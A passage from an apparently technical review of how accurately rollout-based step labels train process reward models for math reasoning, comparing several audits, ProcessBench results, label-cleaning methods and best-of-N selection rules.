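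Rollout labels located errors early mostly on problems with low self-confidence. This matches the calculated example of hard problems, where most "wrong" labels were on sound steps.

Which problems got late labels depended on the completer. With the stronger Qwen model, late labels were concentrated on problems with high self-confidence, which the model could usually solve, presumably even after an error in the prefix. With Llama, they were spread more evenly over easy and hard problems. The team describes similar patterns for two smaller completers, one from each family, but shows the shares of early and late labels only in charts and published no figures for the trade-off between them.

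The most accurate labels came mainly from problems that the completer could usually solve. Even on those problems, the labels often didn't mark the exact step where the error occurred. The first "wrong" label tended to come after the error, and small misses were more common than large ones. This fits the planted-error results, in which errors were easier to repair soon after they were made.

Solutions without any "wrong" label were also more reliable when self-confidence was high, even though strong completers repair errors on easy problems. A solution with a wrong final answer usually fails at the last step, where there is little left to repair. Most solutions that pass at every step therefore have the right answer, and right answers to easy problems seldom come with flawed reasoning.

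The team used these patterns to select and soften its labels. It keeps only solutions to problems on which self-confidence is high. If such a solution has the right answer, every step counts as correct, with no further sampling. If the answer is wrong, completions locate the first failing step, and the two steps before it receive soft labels, since the real error may be there. The soft labels are also adjusted for the completer's ability:

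adjusted label = min(soft label / self-confidence, 1)

If the completer in the bakery example solves the problem from the start seven times in eight, the sound first step gets 0.875 / 0.875 = 1. The faulty subtraction gets 0.125 / 0.875, or about 0.14, instead of a hard label of 1. The third step, which has no successes, stays at 0. The label now drops at the faulty step, although the first label of exactly 0 still comes one step late. Like the EpicPRM ratio, the adjustment also penalises a sound step that leaves the completer with difficult work.

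With this treatment, the noise ratio fell from 56.2% to 19.1% for Llama and from 51.8% to 29.4% for Qwen. Part of this drop presumably comes from leaving out hard problems rather than labelling them better. The team doesn't explain how it counts a softened label, so the before and after figures may not be fully comparable. Qwen's smaller gain fits the rest of the evidence, since selecting problems Qwen can solve removes early labels but keeps the problems on which it tends to label late.

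### Comparing the audits

The table brings the results together. The last column shows which comparisons are reasonable.

| Audit | Completer | K | Problems | Unit | Result | Comparable with |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wang and colleagues | LLaMA2-70B | 4 | GSM8K | 160 steps | 86% agree | The 13B result; roughly, Havrilla and colleagues |
| Wang and colleagues | LLaMA2-13B | 4 | GSM8K | 160 steps | 85.0% agree | The 70B result |
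| Havrilla and colleagues | A model from early 2024 | 8, with a filter | GSM8K | 257 steps | 94% agree | Roughly, Wang and colleagues |
| Xie and colleagues | Seven Qwen2.5 models | Not stated | PRM800K test subset | Steps, number not stated | 61.0–66.5% agree; F1 for flawed steps 52.1–69.8% | Only each other |
| EpicPRM | Probably two models, with 7B and 8B parameters | 16 or more | PRM800K | 1,000 steps | Some flawed steps pass; no rate given | None |
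| *SCAN* | Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 8 | ProcessBench | Solutions | First error misplaced in 56.2% | The Qwen result |
| *SCAN* | Qwen2.5-Math-7B-Instruct | 8 | ProcessBench | Solutions | First error misplaced in 51.8% | The Llama result |

Even the audits that count steps can't be compared to measure how much harder problems reduce label accuracy, because accuracy also depends on the share of flawed steps, even with the same error rates. In the calculated example of easy problems, nearly all sound steps pass, as do 57% of flawed ones. At those rates, the labels are right 89% of the time if 80% of steps are sound, but only 71% of the time if 50% are. Xie and colleagues' subset contains roughly as many flawed steps as sound ones, and Wang and colleagues don't report the mix in theirs. The gap between 86% and about 65% could therefore come partly from the mix of steps in the samples and partly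 from harder or less familiar problems.

Comparisons are most informative within a single audit, where the problems and human labels stay the same. Among Xie and colleagues' completers, using a larger general-purpose model didn't fix the mislabeling. In the ProcessBench audit, the mathematical Qwen model located the first error correctly a little more often than the Llama model, but was still wrong on about half of the solutions.

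The published figures in the table do not include separate false-positive or false-negative rates. With an overall agreement of 86%, nearly all the mistakes could be flawed steps labelled correct, or nearly all could be sound steps labelled wrong, and a developer would need opposite remedies for these. Publishing how many sound steps and how many flawed steps received each label would distinguish the two cases. These counts would also let a developer estimate the labels' accuracy on a dataset with a different share of flawed steps, if the problems and the completer were similar. All five audits use written mathematics problems, so their results may not apply to code or to problems with images, where completers make and repair different kinds of mistakes.

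## What reward models trained on the labels reveal

A developer can also judge a set of labels by training a PRM on them and testing it on solutions that people have marked. This evidence is indirect, because a PRM that accepts a flawed step may have learned to do so from mislabelled steps, but it may also be too weak to detect the error or have been trained on few errors of that kind. Isolating the effect of label quality requires comparing two PRMs that differ only in their labels.

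### The same solutions with different labels

Zhang and colleagues come closest to that. They labelled 860,000 solutions written by Qwen2-Math-Instruct models in two ways. One set of hard labels came from rollouts by the newer Qwen2.5-Math-Instruct models, and the other came from an LLM judge, Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct, which read every step. They then trained the same seven-billion-parameter model separately on each set, on Math-Shepherd's data and on PRM800K.

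The table gives the average ProcessBench F1. It then gives the two accuracies used to calculate F1, for the easiest and hardest problems. These are the share of first errors located and the share of error-free solutions accepted as correct.

| Source of labels | Solutions | Average F1 | GSM8K: located / passed | Omni-MATH: located / passed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rollouts (Math-Shepherd) | 440,000 | 28.9 | 46.4% / 95.9% | 4.0% / 95.0% |
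| Rollouts (Zhang and colleagues) | 860,000 | 40.1 | 62.3% / 91.2% | 12.1% / 54.4% |
| LLM judge | 860,000 | 46.5 | 44.0% / 99.0% | 22.3% / 95.4% |
| People (PRM800K) | 264,000 | 56.5 | 53.1% / 95.3% | 29.8% / 86.1% |

The second and third rows use the same solutions, and the judge's labels give an F1 6.4 points higher overall. But the rollout labels do better on GSM8K (74.0 compared with 60.9) and nearly as well on MATH. Almost all of the judge's advantage comes from the olympiad problems, where its labels roughly double the F1 (39.4 compared with 19.4 on OlympiadBench, and 36.1 compared with 19.8 on Omni-MATH). On hard problems, completers also fail more often after sound steps, and right answers more often come from flawed reasoning.

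The judge itself scores only 61.2 on ProcessBench, so its labels must contain many mistakes. The comparison shows that this PRM learned less about errors from rollout labels than from the judge's labels, but it doesn't measure how accurate either set is.

Training on PRM800K adds another ten points with less than a third as many solutions. The solutions differ as well as the labels, so some of this gain may come from OpenAI's preference for convincing wrong solutions rather than from the human labels. Still, labels on MATH problems alone transferred notably well to olympiad problems.

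### Missed errors and false alarms

The two accuracies show more clearly than F1 which way a PRM errs. The PRM trained on Math-Shepherd's data locates 4.0% of the errors on Omni-MATH and passes 95.0% of the error-free solutions. It rejects almost nothing, as one would expect if many flawed steps in its training data were labeled "correct".

Xie and colleagues trained a PRM of similar size on 128,000 solutions with plain rollout labels. On Omni-MATH, it locates 12.9% of the errors and passes only 54.6% of the error-free solutions. Zhang and colleagues' rollout-trained PRM performs almost the same (12.1% and 54.4%). Both groups used Qwen2.5-Math models as completers.

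Wrongly rejecting one step fails the whole solution, so a reward model that independently rejects just 6% of sound steps would produce a pass rate this low on ten-step solutions.

False alarms also lower the other accuracy. If a PRM rejects a sound step before the first error, it has put the error in the wrong place, and the solution counts as a miss. A rough correction is possible. Let a be the share of errors located and b the share of error-free solutions passed. If a flawed solution has, before its first error, about half as many sound steps as an error-free solution has in total, the PRM gets through them with probability √b. The share of first errors it rejects on reaching them is then

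d ≈ a / √b

For Xie and colleagues' PRM on Omni-MATH, d is 0.129 / √0.546, or about 17%. It is 4% for the PRM trained on Math-Shepherd's data, 23% for the judge-trained one and 32% for the one trained on PRM800K. The 17% may be somewhat too low, because flawed solutions tend to come from harder problems, where false alarms are probably more common. Even so, this PRM seems to miss most first errors and also reject sound steps.

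More rollout labels made the second problem worse. When Zhang and colleagues also trained a PRM on about three million solutions, average F1 barely moved, from 40.1 to 40.2, while F1 on GSM8K rose from 74.0 to 77.0. But the share of error-free solutions that the PRM passed fell from 41.3% to 28.0% on OlympiadBench and from 54.4% to 41.9% on Omni-MATH. A PRM that learned the completers' failures on hard problems more thoroughly would show these drops. However, the larger dataset also included solutions by newer models, so quantity was not the only change.

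Inferring label errors from a PRM's errors is risky, as a comparison by Yang and colleagues shows. They used steps from long solutions to test two PRMs trained on Math-Shepherd data, the released Math-Shepherd model and one they had fine-tuned themselves.

| PRM | Sound steps accepted | Accepted steps that are sound |
|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuned by Yang and colleagues | 99.4% | 61.3% |
| Released Math-Shepherd model | 37.6% | 86.3% |

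By these figures, the first PRM accepts about ten times as many flawed steps as the second. The labels should be largely the same, so most of the difference must come from the underlying model, the training or how each PRM's scores relate to the cut-off. The two PRMs differ in the same way on ProcessBench, but by less. On Omni-MATH, the released model locates 14.2% of errors and passes 73.0% of error-free solutions, compared with 4.0% and 95.0% for Zhang and colleagues' version.

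Math-Shepherd's labels came from LLemma-7B, a weaker model than the Qwen completers, and a weaker completer should produce more false negatives. Yet Zhang and colleagues' PRM trained on those labels is the lenient one. Easier problems don't explain the leniency, because Xie and colleagues also drew their problems from GSM8K and MATH. An excess of false positives in Math-Shepherd is therefore a plausible explanation for the 4.0% and 95.0%, but the PRM's behaviour alone can't establish it.

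### Two scored solutions

Xie and colleagues print the step scores for two solutions that illustrate both kinds of mistake. One problem asks for the sum of the smallest and largest prime factors of 10,101, which is 40 because 10,101 = 3 × 7 × 13 × 37. The solution divides out 3 and 7 correctly but treats the remaining 481 as prime and answers 484. The table shows scores from the PRM trained on plain rollout labels and from one trained after an LLM judge had discounted completions that repair the step.

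| Step | Plain rollout labels | Corrected labels |
|---|---|---|
| 10,101 = 3 × 3,367 | 91.4 | 89.6 |
| 3,367 ÷ 7 = 481 | 90.1 | 88.7 |
| 7 and 481 are both prime | 88.9 | 42.6 |
| The smallest factor is 3 and the largest is 481 | 86.7 | 49.3 |
| 3 + 481 = 484 | 61.5 | 32.4 |
| The answer is 484 | 58.9 | 30.8 |

With a cut-off of 50, the first PRM accepts the entire solution. Rollout-based labels tend to mark errors like the claim about 481 as correct, because a completer that tries dividing by 13 will find the missing factors. The PRM's scores drop once the sum appears and there is less chance to recover. But 58.9 is far too high a forecast for a solution that has already given the wrong answer, so here the PRM predicts success poorly and also scores the flawed step too high.

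The other problem asks for 2121 − 212 in base 3. The solution converts the numbers to 70 and 23, subtracts to get 47, and converts back to get the correct answer, 1202. The PRM trained on plain rollout labels scores the first conversion at 90.8 but the second, a correct step of the same kind, at 40.3. The PRM trained on corrected labels scores the second conversion at 90.6.

Xie and colleagues call the conversion of 212 correct, and the result is right. But the printed line reads 2 × 3² + 1 × 3¹ + 1 = 18 + 3 + 2, and the final 1 on the left side should be a 2. This may be a typing error in the paper. If the error was in the solution itself, a strict marker could object to the step, and the low score would be easier to defend. Xie and colleagues chose both solutions as illustrations, so they can't be used to estimate how common such scores are.

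### Flawed solutions with right answers

Rollout labels should be least reliable on flawed solutions that still reach the right answer. Zhang and colleagues measured how often each of their four PRMs located the error in ProcessBench's 521 solutions of this kind:

- Math-Shepherd's rollout labels: 3.8%
- their own rollout labels: 22.2%
- the LLM judge's labels: 26.2%
- PRM800K's human labels: 38.2%

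The figures fall in the expected order, but the gap between the second and third is weak evidence. The averages weight the four sources of problems equally, though GSM8K contributes only seven of the 521 solutions. Finding one more GSM8K error would raise an average by 3.6 points, nearly the whole gap.

A better test is whether a right answer makes a PRM more lenient. Zhang and colleagues publish enough detail to work this out for two of the PRMs. Half of the ProcessBench solutions from each source have a wrong answer, and all of those contain an error, so the solutions with right answers can be subtracted from the totals. Leaving out GSM8K gives the following:

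| Labels used in training | Errors located, wrong answer | Errors located, right answer |
|---|---|---|
| Rollouts (Math-Shepherd) | 172 of 1,500 (11%) | 19 of 514 (4%) |
| People (PRM800K) | 576 of 1,500 (38%) | 171 of 514 (33%) |

The rollout-trained PRM detects errors two thirds less often when the final answer is right, while the human-trained PRM detects them only about an eighth less often. Errors behind right answers may well be subtler, which would affect both PRMs, but the much steeper drop for the rollout-trained PRM suggests that it relies heavily on whether the solution is heading toward a right answer. False positives in these solutions do the most harm to anyone who wants a PRM to check reasoning, because the final answer gives no sign that something is wrong.

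### Changing the labels

Other experiments keep the solutions fixed and change the labels. Zhang and colleagues used the three-million-solution dataset and raised the share of a step's completions that had to succeed for the step to count as correct. They started from a threshold of 0, where any success is enough.

| Threshold | ProcessBench F1 | Best-of-8 accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 40.2 | 65.5% |
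| 1/8 | 40.2 | 65.3% |
| 2/8 | 39.0 | 65.0% |
| 3/8 | 37.9 | 64.8% |
| 4/8 | 36.6 | 64.9% |
| 5/8 | 35.6 | 64.5% |
| 6/8 | 33.6 | 64.6% |
| 7/8 | 29.5 | 64.4% |

Neither measure improves at any higher threshold. F1 should have risen at first if false positives were the main problem and a stricter threshold removed them without adding many false negatives.

With eight completions and no other information, the one-success rule is the best of these thresholds, but this doesn't mean that one false negative does more harm than one false positive. Sound steps probably outnumber flawed ones in the data, so a stricter threshold may spoil more labels than it corrects. Stricter thresholds probably also left shorter solutions to train on, because the data stops at the first "wrong" label. And false alarms lower both of the accuracies that ProcessBench F1 combines, whereas a lenient PRM loses accuracy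 only on flawed solutions.

Soft labels don't require a threshold. Training on them with the same three million solutions also gave an F1 of 40.2, so on this measure it made no difference whether a sound step on a hard problem was labeled 1 or 0.25. The choice did make a difference after Zhang and colleagues filtered the data, keeping only the 1.5 million solutions for which the rollouts and the LLM judge agreed on the position of the first error.

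| Labels | F1 before filtering | F1 after filtering |
|---|---|---|
| Hard | 40.2 | 66.5 |
| Soft | 40.2 | 49.3 |

Zhang and colleagues think noise had previously hidden the difference. The filter checks only the location of the first error. In the solutions that remain, the hard labels match the judge's, but a soft label can still give a low score to a step that both methods accept, because the completer often fails afterwards. The 17-point gap is therefore a fair indication of how much performance is lost by penalising sound steps for the difficulty of the work ahead.

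Filtering also helped on the smaller dataset. It kept only about 350,000 of the 860,000 rollout-labelled solutions, yet F1 rose from 40.1 to 46.3. The other 60% were apparently lowering performance overall. But training on the judge's labels for all 860,000 gives an F1 of 46.5, so the gain from filtering may come mainly from the judge. The result doesn't show that the rollouts contributed anything beyond reducing the amount of training data needed.

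Xie and colleagues use a narrower correction, in which the judge reclassifies only successful completions that repair the step. They trained one PRM on the original labels and another on the corrected labels. For a third, they repeatedly replaced a label with the PRM's own score wherever the two differed by more than a set amount.

Several F1 values in their results don't match the accuracies printed beside them. On OlympiadBench, for instance, the second PRM locates 22.5% of errors and passes 61.2% of error-free solutions, which gives an F1 of 32.9 rather than the published 28.8. The table includes averages recomputed from the accuracies.

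| Training labels | Published F1 | Recomputed F1 | Errors located | Error-free solutions passed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain rollouts | 30.4 | 31.1 | 20% | 71% |
| Repairs discounted | 44.3 | 47.0 | 35% | 72% |
| Labels also revised during training | 57.4 | 57.7 | 47% | 74% |

The improvement remains after the recalculation, though more of it now comes from the first correction (15.9 points) than from the second (10.7). The paper's text also gives an Omni-MATH score of 57.4 for the last PRM, but its table gives 42.8, so the exact sizes of the gains are somewhat uncertain.

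Like a higher threshold, the first correction can only change labels from "correct" to "wrong". Yet it raised the share of errors located by 15 points without lowering the pass rate. Together with the threshold experiment, this suggests that false positives are harmful, but that removing them indiscriminately creates false negatives that do more harm. The stable pass rate is a little surprising, because the comparison with PRM800K implied that about a third of the judge's changes were mistaken.

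Xie and colleagues present the second correction as a remedy for false negatives. Such a remedy should have raised the pass rate most, but the pass rate rose by only two points, while the share of errors located rose by twelve. Fewer false alarms before the first error could explain part of the twelve-point rise.

### Choosing among sampled solutions

The label sources rank differently on best-of-8. Zhang and colleagues had Qwen2.5-Math-7B-Instruct write eight solutions to each problem in seven test sets, and scored each solution by the product of its step scores. The PRM trained on 860,000 rollout-labelled solutions picked a right answer 65.9% of the time, compared with 65.3% for the PRM trained on the judge's labels and 64.9% for the one trained on PRM800K.

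The lead is small, and more than two thirds of the lead over PRM800K comes from one test set, Minerva Math (41.9% compared with 37.1%). None of the three PRMs beat majority voting, which scored 66.2%. Still, the PRMs' ranking is the reverse of the one on ProcessBench. Zhang and colleagues attribute the reversal to best-of-8 scoring, which can penalize a PRM for marking down a flawed solution with a right answer but not for overlooking the flaw.

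Zhang and colleagues compared three rules for combining step scores and found that the choice of rule matters as much as the labels do. The figures are best-of-8 accuracy in per cent.

| Labels used in training | Lowest step | Product | Last step |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rollouts, hard, 860,000 | 64.1 | 65.9 | 66.7 |
| Rollouts, hard, 3 million | 64.0 | 65.5 | 66.9 |
| Rollouts, soft, 3 million | 63.7 | 64.4 | 65.5 |
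| Rollouts (Math-Shepherd) | 64.9 | 64.3 | 65.4 |
| People (PRM800K) | 65.6 | 64.9 | 64.7 |
| LLM judge | 65.6 | 65.3 | 65.3 |

All four PRMs trained on rollout labels do best when a solution is scored by its last step alone, and two of them then beat majority voting. The two PRMs not trained on rollout labels do best when a solution is scored by its lowest step score. This fits the argument that rollout labels teach a PRM to predict success. If every step score predicts the same outcome, multiplying the scores counts the same doubts repeatedly, while the last score already takes the whole solution into account. The last step's rollout label also records little more than whether the answer is right, so a PRM that scores solutions by that step alone is close to an outcome reward model.

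However, better results from scoring solutions by their last step are not a reliable sign that a reward model was trained on rollout labels. *SPARE*, by Rizvi, Zhu and Gurevych, uses a language model to label steps by comparing them with a reference solution, and it also scores solutions by their last step because doing so works better for selection.

Some evidence also counts against the idea that rollout-trained PRMs simply predict whether a solution will reach the right answer. Yang and colleagues tested the released Math-Shepherd model on long solutions that all had right answers. The model classified 79% of the error-free solutions as correct, but only 27% of those in which the writer had made an error and then fixed it. A model that predicted final answers well would accept both kinds by the end. However, long, self-correcting solutions are unlike anything in Math-Shepherd's data, so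 the model may just perform poorly on unfamiliar input.

Yang and colleagues also compared rollout labels with labels from an LLM judge, and here the PRM trained on the judge's labels did better at best-of-N as well. Their fine-tuned Qwen model wrote eight solutions per training problem and the completions for the rollout labels. The judge, apparently OpenAI's reasoning model o1, labelled the same solutions. Each PRM then chose among 8 to 64 solutions to each MATH500 problem by the score of the last step, the rule that should suit rollout labels.

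| Writer of the test solutions | PRM trained on rollout labels | PRM trained on the judge's labels |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen | 75.2–76.2% | 77.6–78.6% |
| Llama | 37.0–43.6% | 46.4–51.8% |

The judge leads by two or three points on Qwen's solutions and by eight or nine on Llama's. One would expect a larger gap on another model's solutions if the rollout labels partly reflect what the Qwen completer can do.

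The judge also labelled steps after the first error, which is another difference between the two sets of labels. When Yang and colleagues cut off the judge's labels at the first error in a separate run, accuracy on Qwen's solutions was 76.4% to 78.0%. If that run used the same training solutions, label accuracy can explain only one or two points of the lead. The team gives no step-level scores for the rollout-trained PRM, so the comparison doesn't directly measure its false positives or false negatives.

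Their other results also show how much the underlying model matters. In the main best-of-64 test on MATH500, Math-Shepherd's labels beat PRM800K's by 75.8% to 71.2%, but with a 14-billion-parameter base model, PRM800K's labels did better, by 81.0% to 77.0%.

Label errors can also affect best-of-N results. When Xie and colleagues used their PRMs to choose among eight solutions by a 14-billion-parameter Qwen model, the PRM trained on plain rollout labels chose a correct solution 71.5% of the time, less often than the model's single answer without sampling was correct (72.7%). Discounting repairs raised accuracy to 74.7%, and revising the labels raised it to 75.9%, about the same as majority voting. They averaged the step scores, which may have put the plain rollout labels at a disadvantage.

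### PRMs trained on denoised rollout labels

The best evidence for using rollout labels to judge steps comes from *SCAN*, which cleans the labels by selecting problems and softening labels, without an LLM judge. The smaller of its two datasets has 101,000 solutions to 7,500 MATH problems, labelled by a completer with only 1.5 billion parameters. A PRM trained on this dataset reaches an F1 of 56.8, about the same as the 56.5 of one trained on PRM800K. Adding 97,000 solutions labelled by two other completers raises the F1 to 59.1.

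The paper's headline gain of 39.2 points overstates the effect of the cleaning. It compares the 59.1 with the 19.9 that Qwen2.5-Math-7B-Instruct scores when asked to find errors without any PRM training. The relevant baseline is a PRM trained on the uncleaned labels. The team plots that PRM's performance but gives no figures in the text, and reports that it soon overfits to the noise.

Cleaned labels also worked well for choosing among solutions. On four test sets, the PRM trained on the larger dataset chose a right answer from eight solutions 70.1% of the time, compared with 69.3% for a PRM trained on PRM800K and 68.7% for majority voting.

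An F1 level with PRM800K's hides a very different balance of errors on hard problems:

| Training data | OlympiadBench: located / passed | Omni-MATH: located / passed |
|---|---|---|
| PRM800K | 35.7% / 87.3% | 29.8% / 86.1% |
| *SCAN*, 101,000 solutions | 44.9% / 45.4% | 41.6% / 52.7% |
| *SCAN*, 197,000 solutions | 44.2% / 47.8% | 37.8% / 53.1% |

The PRMs trained on denoised rollouts find more of the first errors than the PRM trained on human labels, but they reject about half of the error-free solutions. Denoising seems to have removed much of the leniency but little of the harshness, possibly because the method drops problems that are hard for the completer, which leaves little sound work on them in the training data. Unfamiliar problems can't be the whole explanation, since PRM800K also covers only MATH and the PRM trained on it accepts 87% of the error-free solutions on OlympiadBench.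 A developer who wants to flag doubtful steps for a person to check might accept the false rejections, but one who discards every solution with a rejected step would lose about half of the sound olympiad solutions.
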